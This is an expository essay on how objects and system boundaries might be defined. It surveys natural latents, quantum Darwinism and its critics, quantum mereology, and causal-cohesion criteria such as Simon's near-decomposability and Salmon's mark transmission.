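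Another possible rule is to draw the boundary around every patch of space that reveals the latent. The result depends on which latent you start from. A cup that has cooled to room temperature shares that temperature with the table and the air, so the rule would put a boundary around the whole room. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* describes two gas-filled pistons pushing against each other, each at its own temperature but with a shared pressure. The rule would count them as two things if you started from temperature and as one if you started from pressure.

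Estimating the latent is also circular, because it requires the right patches, which can't be found without the latent. The post discusses the same problem for the concept of a dog, whose general properties come from a set of dogs that somebody has to pick out first. It answers that clustering algorithms routinely deal with this circularity by updating the groups and their properties in turn. Beck and Ramstead's search for moving blankets does the same with labels and latents. There may be several stable solutions, but usually not many.

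A commenter objected that clustering still requires someone to know which features to look at, such as fur, barking or genes. The post responds that the best clusters hardly depend on this choice, because dogs form a group by any of these measures. This is plausible for dogs, but another commenter pointed out that every subset of dogs, such as grey dogs with three legs, could have its own natural latent. Two natural latents over the same parts must match, but the theorem doesn't limit how many sets of parts have one.

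Even a latent that seems specific to one object can be inferred from things outside it. The chair's position can be inferred from each leg, but also from its shadow, the dents it leaves in the carpet and the light it reflects around the room. A boundary around everything that revealed the position would include all of these. Quantum Darwinism, a theory in physics, instead treats such copies of information as records that an object leaves in its surroundings.

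## Quantum Darwinism and the many records of one state

Two people looking at the same cup receive different photons but agree about where it is. Quantum Darwinism is a theory of how the photons come to carry separate copies of the cup's position, and why they carry that rather than some other property. To apply it, physicists first choose a system, such as the cup, and then calculate which of its properties leave many records in the environment (whatever the system interacts with).

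The agreement needs explaining because measuring a quantum system generally changes its state. If the first person's measurement altered the cup, the second might find something different.

### From superposition to decoherence

The simplest quantum system is a qubit, which gives either 0 or 1 when you measure it in the standard way. It can also be in a superposition of the two, written (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, where each result has probability 1/2. This is different from a qubit that is already 0 or 1 without anyone knowing which. A second type of measurement, with possible results "plus" and "minus", always gives plus for this superposition but a random result for a qubit that is definitely 0 or 1.

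Physicists call a measurable quantity an observable. "0 or 1" and "plus or minus" are incompatible observables, because measuring either one makes the result of the other random.

Suppose a second qubit, in the environment, starts at 0 and interacts with the first so that their values match. The pair is then in the state (|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2. The qubits are entangled, meaning the pair has a definite state but neither qubit has one of its own. If you measure only the first qubit, even plus and minus are now equally likely. That qubit behaves exactly like one that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. This loss of superposition through entanglement with the environment is called decoherence.

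A qubit that started as 0 or 1 would have come through the interaction unchanged. States that survive interaction with the environment in this way are called pointer states, and the observable that distinguishes them is the pointer observable. Wojciech Zurek's *Quantum Darwinism* (2009) explains why position is special for larger objects. Interactions tend to depend on distance, so information about position passes most readily into the environment. A cup can therefore stay in one place, but a superposition of the cup in two places quickly decoheres.

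### Objectivity through many copies

A single record in the environment is enough for decoherence, but not for people to agree on the system's state. People who don't know the pointer states could still measure the wrong observable and change the system. Zurek points out that people rarely measure things directly, and instead intercept a small part of the environment, usually some light. If the environment holds many copies of the same information, each person can use a different copy without disturbing the system or anyone else's copy.

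Ollivier, Poulin and Zurek, in *Objective properties from subjective quantum states*, define a property as objective if many observers can:

- access it at the same time
- find out what it is without prior knowledge
- reach a consensus about it without prior agreement

A property is "objective" here if independent observers can discover it and agree about it. This is weaker than saying that the property would exist without them. The definition is meant to avoid assuming a reality that exists before anyone looks.

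To count the copies, you need the mutual information between the system S and a fragment F of the environment:

I(S:F) = H(S) + H(F) − H(S,F)

The formula also holds for classical variables, but here H is the von Neumann entropy, the uncertainty about the result of the most predictable complete measurement. A qubit in the superposition above has an entropy of 0 bits, because measuring whether it is in the plus or minus state is certain to give plus. A qubit entangled with a matching partner has an entropy of 1 bit, because any measurement on it alone has two equally likely results.

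The redundancy is the largest number of non-overlapping fragments that each provide all but a small fraction δ of the classical information about the system, H(S). This tolerated fraction is called the deficit.

### One qubit and ten records

Suppose a system qubit starts in an equal superposition and ten environment qubits each interact with it so that they match it. The result is:

(|0⟩|0000000000⟩ + |1⟩|1111111111⟩)/√2

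| Fragment | H(S) | H(F) | H(S,F) | I(S:F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any 1 to 9 environment qubits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |
| All 10 environment qubits | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 bits |

If you leave out even one environment qubit, the system and the remaining environment qubits behave like classical bits that are all 0 or all 1 with equal probability. One environment qubit then gives you the whole bit of information about the system, and eight more add nothing. Since each of the ten environment qubits is enough by itself, the redundancy is 10.

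The second bit has no classical counterpart. The eleven qubits together are in a definite state, so their joint entropy is zero even though each qubit is maximally uncertain. You can detect the extra correlation only by measuring the whole environment.

When records are imperfect, the redundancy depends on the deficit you tolerate. Suppose noise flips each environment qubit with 1% probability. One qubit then provides about 0.92 bits, which is enough if you tolerate a deficit of 10%, so the redundancy is still 10. If you tolerate only 5%, each fragment needs two qubits, which together provide about 0.98 bits, and the redundancy falls to 5.

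Most quantum states contain no such copies. Zurek notes that for a typical random state of a system and its environment, a fragment smaller than half the environment reveals almost nothing about the system, while a larger one reveals nearly everything. Redundancy results from the particular way systems and their environments interact.

### Objects in ordinary light

A single photon can't reveal where a cup is. In *Environment as a Witness*, Ollivier, Poulin and Zurek suggest that perhaps 1,000 photons could reveal an object's position. If a billion photons had bounced off the cup and any 1,000 of them were enough, the redundancy would be a million. These numbers are only illustrative. *Roads to objectivity* (Korbicz, 2021) cites a 2010 calculation by Riedel and Zurek as showing that many copies form when an environment scatters off an object. Riedel and Zurek called the redundancy in scattered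 photons "huge" in their title.

Light carries records unusually well because photons hardly interact with one another. Air molecules also bounce off the cup and may cause most of its decoherence, but they then collide with each other, which makes their records practically unreadable. An environment that starts out completely random can cause decoherence without carrying any readable information. A cup in a dark room may therefore have a well-defined position that nobody can discover from its surroundings.

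### Why only one observable gets copied

Under the no-cloning theorem, no physical process can copy an unknown quantum state. The interaction in the ten-qubit example doesn't violate the theorem, because it copies only the value of one observable, 0 or 1, and destroys the superposition. Two copies of the original superposition would contain all four combinations 00, 01, 10 and 11, but the interaction produces only 00 and 11.

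Ollivier and colleagues prove that no interaction can make perfect records of two incompatible observables in separate parts of the environment. Suppose one fragment contains a perfect record of observable A and the rest of the environment contains a perfect record of B. Reading the record of A has the same effect on the system and environment as measuring A directly, and the same is true of B. Measurements on separate fragments don't disturb each other, so their order doesn't matter. The order of measuring A and B on the system therefore doesn't matter either, which means that A and B are compatible.

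In the ten-qubit example, measuring plus or minus on all eleven qubits always gives an even number of minuses. Someone who has measured the ten environment qubits this way can therefore predict the system's result with certainty. If they miss one qubit, they can only guess. The environment contains complete information about both observables, but it has ten copies of "0 or 1" and only one of "plus or minus", which is spread over all ten qubits.

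This is why Ollivier and colleagues require many copies rather than just complete information. They show that all the observables with many perfect records can be combined into a single most detailed one, π. What a small part of the environment reveals about any other observable σ is then limited to what π reveals about it:

information about σ from a small fragment = I(σ:π)

In the usual models of decoherence, π is the pointer observable. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that π is informative. If the system leaves no proper records, π is constant, just as the natural latent is constant when two parts of the world have nothing in common.

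Ollivier and colleagues also simulated a system interacting with 50 environment qubits. They considered observables at various angles to the pointer observable, with the plus-or-minus observable at 90 degrees. With a deficit of 10%, only observables within about 13 degrees of the pointer observable left redundant records. A stronger or longer interaction changed the number of copies but not which observable was copied. Even observers who measured each environment qubit in a random way eventually learned the pointer observable, because the many copies made up for bad measurements.

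### Dividing the environment differently

The proof requires the records of A and B to be in separate fragments. Fu (2020), in *Uniqueness of the Observable Leaving Redundant Imprints in the Environment*, gives an example where they are not. A system with four pointer states interacts with four environment qubits:

| Grouping of the environment | What each group records |
|---|---|
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | The pointer observable |
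| {1, 3} and {2, 4} | An observable incompatible with it |

Both observables have a redundancy of 2 in the same overall state. Each group in the second row overlaps both groups in the first, so reading a record of one observable leaves no complete record of the other untouched.

This ambiguity disappears if there are enough copies. Suppose an environment of N qubits contains R₁ perfect records of one observable and R₂ of another. The smallest record of the first uses at most N/R₁ qubits, and each of these can belong to only one record of the second. If N/R₁ is less than R₂, at least one record of the second observable is completely separate, so the two observables must be compatible. This gives the condition that Ollivier and colleagues had found:

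R₁ × R₂ > N

Fu's example narrowly fails to meet the condition, because 2 × 2 = 4. The pointer observable is certain to be unique if you count only observables with more than √N copies. For the cup, √N is about 32,000, far below the illustrative million copies. Strictly, though, the condition applies to perfect records.

Fu also shows that two copies can be enough if only certain groupings are considered. If every group in a grouping holds a record of the pointer observable, an incompatible observable can have perfect records only in a second grouping whose groups each overlap with every group in the first. If the original groups are photons arriving at different places, an observer would need access to all those places to read even one record of the incompatible observable. Fu argues that such groupings have no physical significance, because for an observer with access to the entire environment,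 decoherence would never have happened.

This argument works well for light spreading out from a cup. It is less conclusive for a small environment that a single observer can collect in full, and Fu acknowledges that the argument depends on whether the distinction between local and nonlocal observers is physically justified.

More radically, you could redefine the environment's basic parts. In the ten-qubit example, you could describe the environment by the value of the first qubit and whether each of the other nine matches it. The nine answers are always "yes", so they carry no information, and the redundancy falls from 10 to 1. With only one record, the redefined first qubit reveals plus or minus just as well as 0 or 1, so neither observable is special.

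Ollivier and colleagues accept that the choice of basic parts can change which observables are redundantly recorded. They recommend choosing parts that are localised in space, since forces act locally and observers occupy different places. The same advice came up for Markov blankets and natural latents, but the reason for it is stronger here because objectivity is defined by what separate observers can find out, so their locations already matter. For example, measuring plus or minus on the redefined first qubit would require a joint measurement on all ten original qubits, which separate observers couldn't make independently.

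### Stricter tests of objectivity

Quantum mutual information can overstate what an observer is able to learn. When a maximally entangled pair of qubits is mixed with noise in a ratio of three to one, the qubits share about 1.01 bits of mutual information, slightly more than the one bit of entropy in either qubit. But measuring each qubit separately yields at most about 0.46 bits. The remainder, called quantum discord, is correlation that an observer measuring only the fragment can't use to learn about the system.

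For this reason, Korbicz argues that I(S:F) = H(S) is too weak a test of objectivity. He and his collaborators instead worked out what state the system and the observed part of the environment must be in for observers to agree without disturbing anything. They count a measurement as non-disturbing only if it leaves the joint state unchanged, not just the system's own state. They also include a direct measurement of the system as a reference, because observers of the environment could otherwise agree on something that didn't match the system.

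The result is a spectrum broadcast structure. The system is in one of its pointer states, each with some probability, and the state of every observed fragment depends on which pointer state the system is in. A single measurement of a fragment must be able to tell its possible states apart with certainty. If you ignore at least one of the ten environment qubits in the earlier example, the system and the remaining qubits have this structure.

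Strong quantum Darwinism, developed by Le and Olaya-Castro, reaches a similar result by adding conditions on information:

discord between system and observed environment = 0
information that measurements can extract from each fragment = H(S)

The original definition of a spectrum broadcast structure also required the fragments to be independent of one another given the system's pointer state. With this requirement, the pointer state is in effect a natural latent over the fragments. Observers can learn the pointer state from any one fragment (redundancy), and it accounts for everything the fragments have in common (mediation). Korbicz shows that objectivity doesn't need mediation. Observers would still agree about the cup if two photons shared other information unrelated to it.

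The stricter tests rule out correlations that observers can't use, but are harder to apply. Korbicz notes that the information conditions are difficult to calculate even in a standard model of interacting spins. He also says experiments on spectrum broadcast structures in realistic situations are still missing.

### Experiments with photons, diamond and superconducting circuits

The early experiments used very small environments. Korbicz describes one from 2018 in which Ciampini and colleagues prepared four photons, one as the system and three as the environment. The mutual information levelled off, as the theory predicts, when the three were correlated only with the system, but not when they were also correlated with one another.

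In 2019, Chen and colleagues used one photon as the system and five as its environment, and varied how well each environment photon recorded the system. With perfect records, they found the predicted plateau. Poor records can also reveal the system's state if an observer combines them. If the two possible states of one environment photon have an overlap of 0.71, where 0 means perfectly distinguishable, the overlap for a group of five is 0.71⁵, or about 0.18.

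In both experiments, the researchers engineered states that should have contained the copies, so Korbicz finds it unsurprising that the plateau appeared. The results confirm that the equipment produced those states and that the measure behaves as expected, but they don't show that such states are common in nature.

In another 2019 experiment, Unden and colleagues used a naturally occurring interaction. The system was a nitrogen-vacancy centre, a defect in diamond where a nitrogen atom sits next to a missing carbon atom. The surrounding nuclear spins were its environment, and the researchers addressed four of them individually. The classical information that fragments could carry about the centre levelled off at H(S). The researchers didn't measure the discord, so their results don't establish whether the system and environment formed a spectrum broadcast structure.

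Zhu, Salice and colleagues (2025), in *Observation of Quantum Darwinism and the Origin of Classicality with Superconducting Circuits*, used larger environments. In a 12-qubit circuit, two entangled qubits formed the system and the other ten interacted with it through randomly chosen operations, so each of the ten held an imperfect record of the system. The researchers measured the environment and reconstructed the system's state for each result. As the environment grew from two qubits to six and then ten, these states clustered around the two pointer states, 00 and 11. The mutual information curve for this circuit was calculated numerically, not measured.

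They did measure mutual information in a second circuit, with one system qubit, four environment qubits and four more that could disturb the environment. With the disturbance turned off, one environment qubit provided about 1 bit, and adding a second or third made little difference. All four provided about 1.83 bits, compared with an ideal value of 2. The discord stayed close to zero until the fragment included the whole environment. The plateau also persisted under weak disturbance, which is important because real environments are never perfectly passive.

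Reconstructing quantum states in this way becomes impractical for large systems, so Zhu and colleagues proposed a less demanding test that measures one quantity on the system and a single environment qubit. This quantity should be zero once the records have formed, and in their circuit it was close to zero at the same settings that produced the plateau.

The researchers describe their results as a complete verification of the predictions of quantum Darwinism. This is fair for the circuit, where one qubit's state did leave several readable records. But they had programmed the operations that made the copies, and had chosen in advance which qubits were the system and which were the environment.

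## Whether redundant records show which systems exist

In quantum Darwinism, you can count records only after someone has chosen the system, as Zurek has acknowledged. Physicists represent a thing's possible states by an abstract space, called a Hilbert space, and an energy operator, called the Hamiltonian, determines how the state changes. In 1998 Zurek wrote that a way of defining systems from the Hamiltonian and Hilbert space of everything "would undoubtedly be most useful". Fields (2010), in *Classical system boundaries cannot be determined within quantum Darwinism*, quotes this remark and notes that Zurek's later papers take it as an axiom that "systems exist". Zurek gives a reason for starting there in *Quantum Darwinism and Envariance*, where he points out that the problems of interpreting quantum physics don't arise in a universe without subsystems.

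The axiom doesn't specify which systems exist, and choosing the candidate with the highest redundancy doesn't settle the question, as a small example shows. Let two qubits represent the two halves of a rigid cup, and suppose that they and ten environment qubits all match, as in the earlier ten-qubit example. If the system is the whole cup, the environment holds 10 records of its state. If the system is the left half, the right half is part of the environment and also holds a record, so there are 11.

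Two unrelated objects taken together can also have the same redundancy as a single object. If two cups in different rooms each have their own ten environment qubits recording them, each cup has a redundancy of 10. The two cups together also have a redundancy of 10, because you can form ten pairs of qubits, one from each cup's set, and each pair records both cups.

### Two pointers that both read 5

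In *Quantum Darwinism requires an extra-theoretical assumption of encoding redundancy* (2010), Chris Fields imagines two observers in separate parts of the environment, each with an instrument whose pointer reads 5. The observers may have two records of one system, or records of two similar systems that happen to be in the same state. An unseen technician may also be calibrating one of the instruments, with 5 as the chosen test value.

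To find out whether both pointers record the same system, the observers could trace the wires back from each instrument. As they trace further, they treat more of the environment as part of their apparatus. Eventually the next step disturbs the system, and they no longer have independent records. Fields concludes that the observers have to assume that both pointers record one system. He calls quantum Darwinism circular because this assumption rests on ordinary classical observation, which the theory was supposed to explain. He counts even the belief that a tree seen from two angles is one tree as a classical assumption.

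The observers can get better evidence than this without touching the system. Suppose each pointer has ten equally likely values and changes unpredictably between readings. The probability that two unrelated systems would agree on twenty readings in a row is then 1 in 10²⁰. Fields asks for conclusive proof, which experimenters don't normally need.

But repeated agreement shows only that the readings have a common source. Two televisions tuned to the same channel also agree at every moment, and they are two objects. Fields (2011), in *On the Ollivier-Poulin-Zurek definition of objectivity*, cites Edward Moore's 1956 theorem that signals alone never uniquely determine which machine sent them. If one observer lifted the cup while both watched, they would also learn what moves with what, a fact the records alone didn't contain. Fields objects that handling a system generally changes its state,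 so the two would no longer be making comparable observations. This objection is unconvincing for a cup, since the person lifting it can watch the same light as everyone else.

### A mole of gold

In the next step of the argument, the observers learn exactly which atoms make up the system. It is one mole of gold, about 6 × 10²³ atoms, and its environment is the visible light around it. The observers can work out that the light scatters off the atoms and that the energies are too low to break the atoms apart. But they can't tell whether the atoms form a solid block or a thin gas, which would scatter the light very differently. So they can't calculate the pointer states, and they don't know what a record of the system would look like.

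Fields lists four kinds of information, any of which would be enough:

- the initial quantum state of the gold
- the details of how the gold atoms affect one another
- the details of how they interact with the light
- a closed surface with all the gold inside and all the environment outside

Observers who only intercept distant light can't obtain the first three, and measuring them directly would disturb the gold. In practice, physicists use the surface instead. The most realistic model Fields knew of described a dust grain by its mass, its centre of mass and its permittivity (how it responds to electric fields). The last two depend on where the grain ends. Fields argues that such a boundary is a classical notion, since an exact one would violate the uncertainty principle. He also argues that assuming the boundary amounts to assuming the object. In his view, quantum Darwinism explains how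 something already classical stays classical.

The appeal to the uncertainty principle is weak, because a slightly blurred surface would work just as well for calculating how light scatters off a block. The example also concerns what observers need to know rather than what exists. Gold atoms in a block are in a different physical state from gold atoms in a gas, whether or not anyone draws a surface around them.

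The example starts with the mole of gold already selected, and how to make that selection is a harder question. Half of the gold plus some nearby air is also a collection of atoms with a quantum state, and you couldn't determine from complete knowledge of that state which collection to prefer.

Fields (2012), in *Consistent quantum mechanics admits no mereotopology*, makes the much stronger claim that a Hilbert space can be consistently divided only if its parts don't interact. But physicists routinely divide the Hilbert spaces of interacting qubits, as in the ten-qubit example. The formalism evidently permits such divisions, even if it doesn't single one out.

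### Objective states of a chosen system

A defender can reply that the theory was never about which systems exist. Korbicz stresses that "objectivity" here applies to a system's state, not to the system itself. Fields had considered this reading and rejected it as implausible because it takes the real world for granted, whereas Zurek's stated aim was to explain how the objective classical world emerges.

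Korbicz's reading fits the mathematics better, since every formula for redundancy contains a system S that has to be chosen beforehand. This reading avoids Fields's objection, but it also means that redundancy can't determine which systems are objects. A cup, its left half, and a pair of cups in different rooms can all have objective states in this sense, and the facts that the records show to be public are equally public for all three.

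The dispute also reached the letters page of *Physics Today* in May 2015. Kastner (2015), in *Classical selection and quantum Darwinism*, referred readers to published rebuttals of some of Zurek's key claims. In the printed exchange, which has the same title, one letter objects that the derivation relies on "assumed uncorrelated degrees of freedom", although a universe that follows only the Schrödinger equation would typically start out maximally entangled. If the derivation does need separate, uncorrelated parts at the start, its account of where separate things come from is circular.

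There is a partial answer to this. In *Quantum Mereology*, Carroll and Singh (2020) observe that the early universe had low entropy, which in quantum terms means relatively little entanglement between its parts. They treat this as a known fact that nobody has fully explained. But the amount of entanglement depends on what you count as the parts. Two qubits in the state (|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2 are entangled, but if you redescribe them by the value of the first and whether the two match, there is no entanglement. So assuming low entanglement already involves a choice of parts.

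Auffèves and Grangier (2015) criticised a different premise than Kastner did, that a measurement repeated immediately gives the same result. Zurek had justified this premise by assuming that classical states exist objectively, which is close to what he wanted to derive. Zurek (2015) replied that repeatability is a textbook postulate, not his own, and that it is inconsistent to treat an apparatus as classical from the start when it is made of quantum atoms. His reply is reasonable, but repeatability does not show which systems exist, because repeatable measurements are possible on half a cup as well as on a whole one.

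### Records without a chosen system

Riedel (2017), in *Classical Branch Structure from Spatial Redundancy in a Many-Body Wavefunction*, assumes only that the world consists of many microscopic sites in space, such as a lattice of qubits, without choosing a system in advance. He then looks for information that several separate regions share.

Two regions record each other if a measurement on one always gives the same answer as a measurement on the other, and either answer picks out the same component, or branch, of the overall quantum state. The redundancy of an observable is the number of non-overlapping regions that record it. The ten-qubit example has eleven records of "0 or 1", because the qubit previously treated as the system now counts as a record too. It has two branches, one with every qubit at 0 and one with every qubit at 1.

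In Fu's four-qubit example, two incompatible observables had two records each. Riedel shows that more records don't necessarily rule out such incompatibility, using a state from quantum error correction called the Shor code. In a grid of 10,000 qubits, with 100 rows and 100 columns, the qubits in each row are in a superposition of all 0s and all 1s, with either a plus or a minus sign. The sign is the same for every row, so there are 100 records of it. Because the qubits in each row match, the columns are all alike, and each one records whether its number of 1s is even or odd. This gives 100 records of a second observable, which is incompatible with the first.

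Each row crosses every column, and 100 × 100 is exactly the number of qubits, so this state, like Fu's, narrowly fails the condition R₁ × R₂ > N. Such records are also fragile, because if you lose one qubit from a row, the rest of that row no longer reveals the sign.

Riedel's main theorem excludes cases of this kind. Two observables A and B are compatible if, for any two records of A, some record of B overlaps neither, and the same holds with A and B exchanged. If every pair of observables in a set meets this condition, the set divides the quantum state into a unique collection of branches, and all of those observables have definite values in each branch.

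The theorem doesn't determine which set of observables to use. All the records of one observable could fit inside a single record of an incompatible observable on a larger scale. Riedel therefore fixes a length and counts only observables with at least three records, each in a region no larger than that length, with gaps too wide for any such region to bridge. Given two of these observables, any two records of one can touch at most two records of the other, so the other always has at least one record that they don't touch. All the observables that qualify are compatible, and there is one set of branches for that length.

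Riedel regards this criterion as unfinished because nothing in the theory determines the length. He suggests, "poetically", about 20 cm, which would cover whatever several human brains could record. That length is sensible for explaining why people agree, but it brings human observers back into the definition. He also hasn't shown that the branches remain stable when records are imperfect, or how they would look to observers moving at different speeds.

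The result is of limited use for identifying objects. The fact that a cup is on the left of the table may be recorded in the light, in a photograph, in people's brains and in the cup itself. Because Riedel's definition treats all these records alike, we can use it to establish that the fact is public without first separating the cup from its environment, but it doesn't distinguish the cup from pictures of it.

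### Deriving the parts from the Hamiltonian

Riedel still assumes the microscopic sites. A more ambitious programme, called quantum mereology after the philosophical study of parts and wholes, tries to derive those too. You can regard a four-dimensional Hilbert space as two qubits in infinitely many ways. For example, you can redescribe two qubits by whether they match. Each way is called a factorisation, or tensor product structure. Carroll and Singh ask which factorisation is right, given only the Hamiltonian.

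They look for a division into a system and an environment in which the system behaves almost classically. This has two parts. The system should have pointer states that stay mostly unentangled with the environment, and an observable like position should follow a predictable path without spreading out much. For each candidate factorisation, you start with a localised, unentangled state, let it evolve for a short time, and calculate:

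score = the larger of (entropy from entanglement, entropy from spreading)

The best factorisation has the lowest score, which would rule out one in which a cat became entangled with its surroundings in every possible way at once. They remark that Schrödinger's cat splits, to a good approximation, into two branches rather than a number that grows exponentially with the number of its atoms.

The procedure also takes the sizes of the system and environment as inputs, although Carroll and Singh think it could be extended to choose them. The sizes must multiply to the dimension of the whole, so a seven-dimensional Hilbert space has no parts. Carroll and Singh find that most Hamiltonians have no factorisation with nearly classical behaviour, so when one exists, it reflects something special about the physics. But they describe the right factorisation as the most "useful" one, and they chose classical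 behaviour as the standard of usefulness.

Other researchers have optimised different quantities. *Mereological Quantum Phase Transitions* (2025) selects the division that minimises scrambling, the spread of information from one part through the whole. At certain points, a small change in the Hamiltonian produces a large change in the selected parts. *A Search for Classical Subsystems in Quantum Worlds* (Adil, Rudolph and colleagues, 2024) keeps the Hamiltonian fixed and searches for factorisations with nearly classical subsystems, of which there may be several. A Hamiltonian already presupposes a notion of time, so *Causality from the spectrum* (2026) extends the programme from space to causal order. It reports that classical causality emerges under certain constraints.

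### Why the Hamiltonian leaves many answers

The physicist Cristi Stoica argues that no such method can single out one factorisation. Stoica (2026), in *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"*, starts by counting the options. For n qubits, the number of independent quantities you need to specify a factorisation is:

4ⁿ − 3n − 1

This gives 9 for two qubits and 1,048,545 for ten. Some transformations of the Hilbert space leave the Hamiltonian unchanged. If a rule uses only the Hamiltonian and selects one factorisation, it must also select every factorisation that these transformations can reach from that one. For n qubits, these transformations have at least 2ⁿ independent parameters, while those that leave a factorisation unchanged have only 3n + 1. With ten qubits, the numbers are 1,024 and 31, so the rule leaves at least 993 parameters of the factorisation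 undetermined. The count rules out a unique choice only when there are at least four qubits, but any realistic world has far more.

In *3D-Space and the preferred basis cannot uniquely emerge from the quantum structure* (2021), Stoica had already applied a related theorem to factorisations, environmental decoherence and Carroll and Singh's account of how space emerges. According to Stoica, a 2019 theorem by Cotler, Penington and Ranard concerns only the form of the Hamiltonian when each term involves a few subsystems. Many different factorisations can share that form, although many physicists thought the theorem had derived a unique one from the list of possible energies.

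A rule has more information if it also uses the actual quantum state. *On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory* (Soulas, 2025) presents joint work by Soulas, Guilherme Franzmann and Andrea Di Biagio that uses the state in this way. According to Stoica, their construction identifies every possible state by how it could be reached from the actual one using the Hamiltonian, then specifies how entangled each subsystem must be in each of those states. At most one factorisation meets all of these requirements.

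Stoica accepts that the answer is unique but objects that somebody has to supply an infinite list of numbers. He compares this to entering the electron's mass into a theory by hand and then claiming that it emerges from the theory. He also argues that, as the state changes, either the list has to change with it, or you have to apply the list at one special moment, or the entanglement between the parts never changes, which contradicts observation.

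*No change in Hilbert space fundamentalism* (Stoica, 2026) gives a shorter argument against the view that the Hamiltonian and the state describe everything. On that view, two descriptions represent the same reality if a transformation of the Hilbert space turns one into the other. The passage of time is such a transformation, because it leaves the Hamiltonian unchanged and turns today's state into tomorrow's. Today's world and tomorrow's would therefore be the same, so the view can't account for change.

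A defender could answer that the Hamiltonian and the state describe a whole history, and that the argument shows only that nothing marks one moment as the present. This answers the argument for shifts in time, but the Hamiltonian has many other symmetries. With ten qubits, a shift in time is one of at least 1,024 independent symmetries, and most of the others turn the actual history into a different one that obeys the same laws. The ambiguity can be greater in infinite dimensions. According to *Does the Hamiltonian determine the tensor product structure and the 3d space?* (2024), infinitely many known examples share a Hamiltonian and a state but differ in their factorisation and even in the number of dimensions of space.

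Stoica allows that the programme may succeed for things that don't change, such as the form of the laws. Factorisations related by a symmetry of the Hamiltonian all have the same number of parts, interacting in the same way. It might therefore be possible to infer from a Hamiltonian that a world consists of particles with short-range forces, but not where any of the particles are. Even a unique factorisation into atoms wouldn't determine which atoms make up a cup, and with only 100 atoms there are about 10³⁰ possible collections.

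## Causal cohesion and parts that move and act together

One way to find out which atoms belong together is to push some of them and see what else moves. If you push one end of a stick, the other end moves too. Information alone can't replace this test. Two synchronised clocks with twelve-hour dials share about 9.5 bits of information, because reading one tells you which of 720 minutes the other shows. The time is a natural latent over the clocks, but pushing one along the shelf doesn't move the other.

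Causal-cohesion criteria therefore count parts as one object if acting on one of them affects the others more than it affects the surroundings.

The push test explains why half a thing is a worse object than the whole. Wentworth's leaked-information criterion could explain this only if the halves shared enough hidden information. If you treat the left half of the stick as the object and the right half as part of its surroundings, pushing the left half moves the right half just as much. Half a cup plus a patch of air also fails, because pushing the china moves the other half of the cup but has very little effect on that air.

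### Fast and slow coupling

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between them. In his example, thick walls divide a perfectly insulated building into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. The cubicles start at different temperatures. After several hours, the cubicles in each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

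A smaller case shows how the two timescales arise. Take two rooms with two cubicles each, and let each cubicle's temperature move towards the others:

rate of change of xᵢ = sum over the other cubicles j of cᵢⱼ × (xⱼ − xᵢ)

The coupling c is 1 between cubicles in the same room and 0.01 between any two cubicles in different rooms. Subtracting the equations for two cubicles in the same room shows how quickly their difference shrinks, and subtracting the equations for the room averages does the same for the rooms:

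rate within a room = 2 × 1 + 2 × 0.01 = 2.02
rate between rooms = 4 × 0.01 = 0.04

A difference within a room therefore falls to 37% of its starting value in about 0.5 units of time, while a difference between the rooms takes 25 units. With starting temperatures of 30, 10, 12 and 4 degrees, the cubicles behave as follows:

| Time | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 and 10.0 | 12.0 and 4.0 |
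| 2.5 | 19.5 and 19.4 | 8.6 and 8.5 |
| 100 | 14.1 and 14.1 | 13.9 and 13.9 |

At time 2.5, you can describe the building's temperature with one thermometer per room. Much earlier you need four, one per cubicle, and much later one is enough for the whole building. The rooms count as units only on the intermediate timescale, which exists only because temperatures even out much faster within rooms than between them. If you raise the coupling between rooms to 0.5, the two rates become 3 and 2, and the rooms reach a common temperature almost as quickly as the cubicles within each room do.

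Simon notes that very few imaginable systems are nearly decomposable, but such systems are common in nature. He also gives a reason why strongly bound groups have boundaries. An atom can form only a limited number of strong bonds, and the atoms in a water molecule have used all of theirs, so only weaker forces connect it to other molecules. In a diamond, each added carbon atom can bond to further ones, so the crystal can grow indefinitely.

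But someone has to choose how strong a bond must be to count. Simon puts a typical covalent bond at 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole and a hydrogen bond at about 10. A glass of water consists of separate molecules if the threshold is just below the strength of the covalent bonds, but the molecules form larger groups if it is below that of the hydrogen bonds.

Whether parts count as one unit also depends on what passes between them. You can hold one end of a wooden spoon while the other sits in boiling soup, because heat travels slowly along the wood, whereas a push travels along it almost at once. The two ends are nearly separate for several minutes if we consider heat flow, but they are a single unit throughout if we consider motion. We seem to pick out everyday objects such as spoons more by motion than by heat, and near-decomposability doesn't explain why.

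Simon thought that near-decomposability helps people to understand complex systems and even to "see" their parts. But he also suggested that people may notice nearly decomposable systems because those are the ones they can understand. If so, the match between such systems and familiar objects partly reflects the observer.

### Marks, shadows and conserved quantities

Cohesion at one time doesn't explain why the cup in the cupboard is the same one that was on the table at breakfast. Bertrand Russell proposed in 1948 that a thing's identity over time consists in a "causal line", a series of events in which you can infer some events from others without knowing anything about the environment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes*, Wesley Salmon objected that shadows and spots of light also behave predictably. A rotating lamp can sweep a spot along a distant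 wall faster than light, although nothing travels along the wall.

Salmon's 1984 theory distinguishes real processes by their ability to carry a mark, which is a change made by one local interaction that persists at every later stage without further intervention. Pruss (2007), in *Processes, Marks and Light-Spots*, gives the example of dye tipped into a river, which colours the water downstream. A scratch on a cup is also a mark because it stays on the cup. A bump in the ground deforms the edge of a passing shadow, but this is not a mark because the shadow regains its shape once it has passed the bump.

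Salmon's theory has trouble with what counts as a mark. Early in the morning, the front edge of the Sydney Opera House's shadow is closer to the Harbour Bridge than to the Opera House. Later, the edge crosses the midpoint between them and becomes closer to the Opera House. It acquires this new property at a single place and then keeps it, so by the theory's definition the shadow seems to have carried a mark.

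Salmon also required that the process could continue unchanged without further interactions. This is too strict for sound and water waves, which exist only because neighbouring bits of air or water keep pushing on one another. But without the requirement, the moving spot would count as a causal process if somebody ran along the wall holding a red filter in front of it, because the spot would stay red. A criterion that includes waves and excludes spots of light therefore needs a way to tell interactions that sustain a thing from those that only keep renewing a change to it, as the filter does.

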